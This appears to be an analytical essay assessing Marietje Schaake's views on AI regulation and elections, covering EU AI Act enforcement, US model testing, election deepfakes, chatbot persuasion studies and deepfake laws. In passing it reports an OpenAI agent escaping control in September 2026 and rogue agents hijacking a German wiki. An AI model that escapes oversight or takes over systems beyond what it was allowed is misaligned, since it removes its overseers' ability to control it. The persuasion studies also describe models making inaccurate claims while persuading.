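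On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States, one of the democracies Schaake hoped would lead, had resisted the kind of rules she wanted by proposing a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The new rules also might not cover a system like Maven, which may not count as an autonomous weapon if people make the final decision to strike, as Anthropic's chief executive says they do.

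### Mandatory and voluntary tests

Neither EU law nor any US federal statute requires a public body to test or approve a general-purpose model before release. The AI Act leaves the required tests to developers, who can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to evaluate it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. These agreements are voluntary. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement and states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. California, New York and Illinois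 have gone further, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

| Where | Check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce the risks | Mandatory |
| EU | The AI Office evaluates a model | The Office can insist on it, but a release does not depend on it |
| US, federal | The Commerce Department's centre tests models before release | Voluntary, with five developers |
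| US, federal | The government gets access for up to 30 days before a developer's trusted partners do | Voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers follow rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Mandatory under state law |

American developers may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also discusses three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of these, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, American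 practice has moved close to the review that Schaake discussed in 2024, but without a statute that sets out how the government should use its influence or how a company can appeal.

### Who held the power in 2026

Before August 2026, the EU's access to new models depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because of the short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure access, if needed, once the AI Office had its enforcement powers.

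Those powers were still a few days away when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, an Italian who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a corporate blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that Benifei used the case to call for a more active AI Office. His complaint supports Schaake's claim about power quite directly, because the company decided what a public authority learned and when.

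The new powers did not end this dependence at once. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about a later security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so OpenAI may not have broken the law. In September, Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) quoted Benifei again, this time asking the AI Office to carry out independent evaluations rather than "rely on corporate self-reporting".

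The Office has since become more forceful. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Unlike voluntary requests, formal requests can't be refused without consequence. To that extent, the Act has already moved some power from the companies to a public body.

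The investigations may fail because of the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers models still in testing. The Commission might reply that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding law is weakest during testing, the phase for which the Princeton workshop had discussed independent assessment.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring capability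 by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that did not.

OpenAI's reasoning is close to Schaake's point about competition. It said that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and that its own pause in training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal also says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and OpenAI has asked Congress for binding rules. This makes it harder to describe the company as simply defending its own discretion. But an agreement among developers, with no outside body to check it, would leave the decision with the companies whose internal checks Schaake doubted in 2023. Competition authorities might also object to rivals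 agreeing on how good their products may become. A public regulator could avoid this problem by setting the limits itself.

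## AI, elections and deepfakes

Schaake complained that companies release AI products before outsiders have examined them, and she raised the same concern about elections. In a 2023 column, *When it comes to AI and democracy, we cannot be careful enough*, she wrote that AI already featured in elections although developers had barely tested many of the products. She called AI one of the "wild cards that may well play a decisive role" in 2024, when the US, the EU, India, Indonesia and Mexico were due to vote.

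Schaake pointed out that campaigns were already making synthetic content, such as a Republican National Committee video of a world crumbling after Joe Biden's re-election. Her Stanford colleague Alex Stamos had warned that one person with open-source tools could now produce 100,000 pieces of content, which once took a Russian or Iranian team of 20 to 40 people. AI also made it easier to aim messages at particular audiences, so investigators would find it harder to learn what voters had seen. Meanwhile, social media companies had laid off many of the people who dealt with manipulation.

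She was less definite on video. In her December 2023 review, Schaake saw "a lot of question marks" over how disruptive AI would be for political debate, and called for more attention to the subject. From Davos in January, she reported that the World Economic Forum's annual risk report had listed disinformation, aided by new technology, among the main risks of the year. She was surprised to hear so much about risk at a meeting where companies usually promote their visions of AI. The Forum's ranking is based on a survey of experts, so it measures their concern, not actual damage. She made no prediction in either episode that the 2024 elections could have disproved.

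In April 2024 Schaake discussed Voice Engine, an OpenAI tool that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of recording. OpenAI let a few early testers use it but held back a wide release. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". Schaake replied that nobody needed a limited trial to discover those risks. Criminals had already phoned parents in voices that sounded like their children's, and a fake President Biden had called voters. At a small meeting about a year earlier, someone had asked her to read out a paragraph, and soon afterwards she heard her own voice saying things she had never said. She accepted that voice cloning could help people who had lost their voices through illness, but she wanted independent assessment of all such tools.

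Schaake's second claim was that experts in rich countries overlook synthetic voices and WhatsApp. She drew it from a Stanford conference, where she had listened to people who work on Africa. She called synthetic speech one of the most effective ways to spread disinformation but gave no figures. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so researchers can't simply count what circulates in private chats. Her claim is therefore hard to check, and public lists of deepfakes probably miss many of the recordings she had in mind.

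### Fake recordings and the 2024 elections

Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters there received the call in which a fake Biden asked them not to vote. PolitiFact reports that a political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

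Schaake was right that voice cloning already worked well enough for fraud. No one knows whether this call kept anyone from voting. PolitiFact thought it stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued before the 2024 elections that fears of this kind were exaggerated. AI makes it easier to produce a lie, but the liar still has to get people to see it. They also thought that false stories mostly succeed with people who already agree with them, so extra fakes would compete for the attention of the same partisans and convert few others.

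The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* tested the argument using the magazine WIRED's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. It examined whether somebody meant to deceive in each of the 78 cases and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

Half of the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, for example, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. In the other 39, an actor, an impersonator or a video editor could have produced similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Somebody made Kamala Harris appear to slur her words by slowing down a real recording. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician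 Rahul Gandhi, making him seem to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which catalogues misinformation, found that such "cheap fakes" outnumbered AI-made content by seven to one in the American election.

This is good evidence that AI was not necessary for most of the deception people noticed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about how much the deception mattered, because counting cases doesn't measure their effect on votes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might have gaps, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started earlier. Their cost comparison also slightly understates the change. A national party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but the difference between that and $1 could matter to someone who wants to make fakes of every candidate in a county.

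Other reviews reached similar conclusions. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content around that year's European elections, mostly seen by people who already shared the views in them. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest American falsehoods of the autumn, the story about immigrants eating pets and the rumours about hurricane relief. Another researcher, Daniel Schiff, thought deepfakes had done some harm by increasing hostility between parties, a subtler effect than deceiving people about facts.

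So AI did not play the decisive role that Schaake's column had called possible. But the column is closer to the sceptics than it first appears, because she also blamed the platforms for dismissing their moderators, who deal with distribution. In her short episodes, she talks more about how convincing the fakes are than about how they reach people.

The Republican video is still a relevant example. By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents, according to CyberScoop. The American Prospect (2026) found that most state laws on the subject require campaigns to disclose their use of AI but don't limit it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the magazine that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems".

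### Persuasion in conversation

The reviews of 2024 mostly dealt with material that people watch, hear or read. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections and offer new arguments within seconds. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, tested how persuasive this is.

In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that roughly a third of the change remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. One that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are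 Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough, because someone can move three points on a 100-point scale and still vote the same way.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for their *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement before and after discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and 36 to 42 percent of its effect remained a month later.

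Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. They then moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. This is evidence against the fear, mentioned in Schaake's column, that AI would sway voters by targeting them individually, but her point that targeted messages are hard to investigate remains valid.

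The claims were often wrong. Under the same instruction, the share of accurate claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent. Inaccuracy did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since another model became no more convincing when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to invent its evidence. They concluded that the number of claims mattered most, and that errors were probably a by-product of producing so many.

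A small open model can also do this. An eight-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A campaign or a foreign agency could therefore get much of the effect without an account at a large AI company and without that company's safeguards.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's ability to change people's opinions with that of several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length against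 debaters who had received extra coaching. Speed and volume therefore seem to explain most of the gap.

These results weaken part of the sceptics' case. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it extremely hard to persuade people of false information they disagree with. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. The findings don't directly contradict a claim about false stories, because most of what chatbots told people in the earlier British experiments was accurate. But they show AI can persuade opponents as well as please partisans.

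The sceptics' point about distribution still holds. People in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Few voters may want to argue with a campaign's chatbot about tax policy for nine minutes, and if both parties run one, the effects could partly cancel out. None of these studies measured an effect on an election result.

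Schaake anticipated AI persuasion only in general terms. In December 2023 she mentioned "new means of manipulating" but illustrated the danger with synthetic media, and she did not describe AI that changes people's minds through argument.

### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it, for instance by giving the wrong registration deadline. Schaake did not discuss this in her episodes on elections. Her general complaint about untested products covers this problem, but it also covers almost any other fault in an AI product.

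The importance of the problem depends on how many people ask AI about elections. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults that 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12 percent to learn how to vote, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The two surveys probably asked about different things, and the second survey's broader question would also include people who used AI once out of curiosity.

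For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026. They wrote 15 ordinary questions and five loaded ones for each of ten states, asked them all in English and Spanish, and compared the replies to the ordinary questions with answers they had compiled from official sources. In English, 71 percent of those replies were accurate and complete, 16 percent left out something a voter might need, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. In Spanish, only 55 percent of the replies to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete.

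The models handled deliberate falsehoods much better. When a question assumed, for example, that voting machines were rigged, no model agreed more than 4 percent of the time. In this test, the models therefore spread lies about elections, the danger that worried people most in 2024, less often than they made ordinary mistakes about procedure.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely, and asked each question only once. They also reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that ordinary users get. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. That test had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services by late October, and it also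 found inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates. Accuracy differed substantially between services, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

In a harder test for The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for an address in every American county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and the chatbots often repeated errors from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated.

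As a rough estimate, if 12 percent of adults ask AI how to vote and 12 percent of the answers are outdated or wrong, about 1.4 percent of adults get a bad answer to a given question. Many will notice the mistake or check an official site, and nobody has shown that such errors changed turnout. Still, that share is larger than the winning margin in some close races, and the errors can occur without a propagandist or a distribution network.

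### Sexual deepfakes and the law

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X. In *Will Taylor Swift's AI deepfake problems prompt Congress to act?*, Schaake called election manipulation "a grave concern of mine" but pointed out that the vast majority of deepfakes online are pornographic. She was thinking especially of teenagers whose classmates share such images and who, unlike Swift, don't have many fans to defend them. She wanted technology companies to take more responsibility for preventing people from using their products to make and share these images. She also hoped that Swift and her fans could move Congress to legislate, since both parties seemed interested.

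Five days later, her co-host disagreed about what to focus on. Owen (2024), in *Taylor Swift AI images & the rise of the deepfakes problem*, argued that people had long been able to make such fakes and that the real harm came from spreading them. One of the Swift fakes drew 45 million views and stayed up for 17 hours, while Twitter's algorithm promoted a related hashtag. He suggested making platforms liable for content that their algorithms amplify. He doubted that the United States would do anything, and expected more from Europe, Britain, Australia and Canada.

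Schaake's hope was borne out when Congress passed the Take It Down Act by large majorities. Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Teenage victims did more than Swift to advance the campaign for the law, which fits the case Schaake had stressed.

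The law partly follows Owen, because it puts a duty on platforms as well as on the people who post. But it would have done little about his main example, the Swift fake, which was gone after 17 hours, well inside the law's 48-hour limit. The law also does not make platforms liable for promoting a picture before anyone complains. A shorter deadline would have a drawback, too. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation already object that platforms rushing to meet the current one will take down lawful material after false complaints.

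Owen's pessimism fits the DEFIANCE Act better, at least for the bill's first two years. The bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House let it lapse, and the Senate had to pass it again in January 2026.

As Owen had expected, the EU acted, and its rules also cover political deepfakes. Under the AI Act's transparency duties, which 高 describes, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to label it clearly since 2 August 2026. The same applies, with some exceptions, to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Companies that make the tools must also add an invisible mark that software can detect, although tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fines are the same as those for providers of general-purpose models.

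Labels should help with a party's campaign video, because a party can be identified and fined and has a reputation to protect. They will do less against a foreign intelligence service or a recording forwarded on WhatsApp, the route that Schaake said experts were neglecting. They do almost nothing for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the picture humiliates the victim even if everyone knows it is fake.

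The AI Omnibus goes further than labelling for those victims by banning systems that generate such images. The ban applies to the tool's supplier, whereas the American law punishes publication and orders removal. Because the ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, it is not yet clear how regulators will treat a general image generator whose users get around its safeguards.
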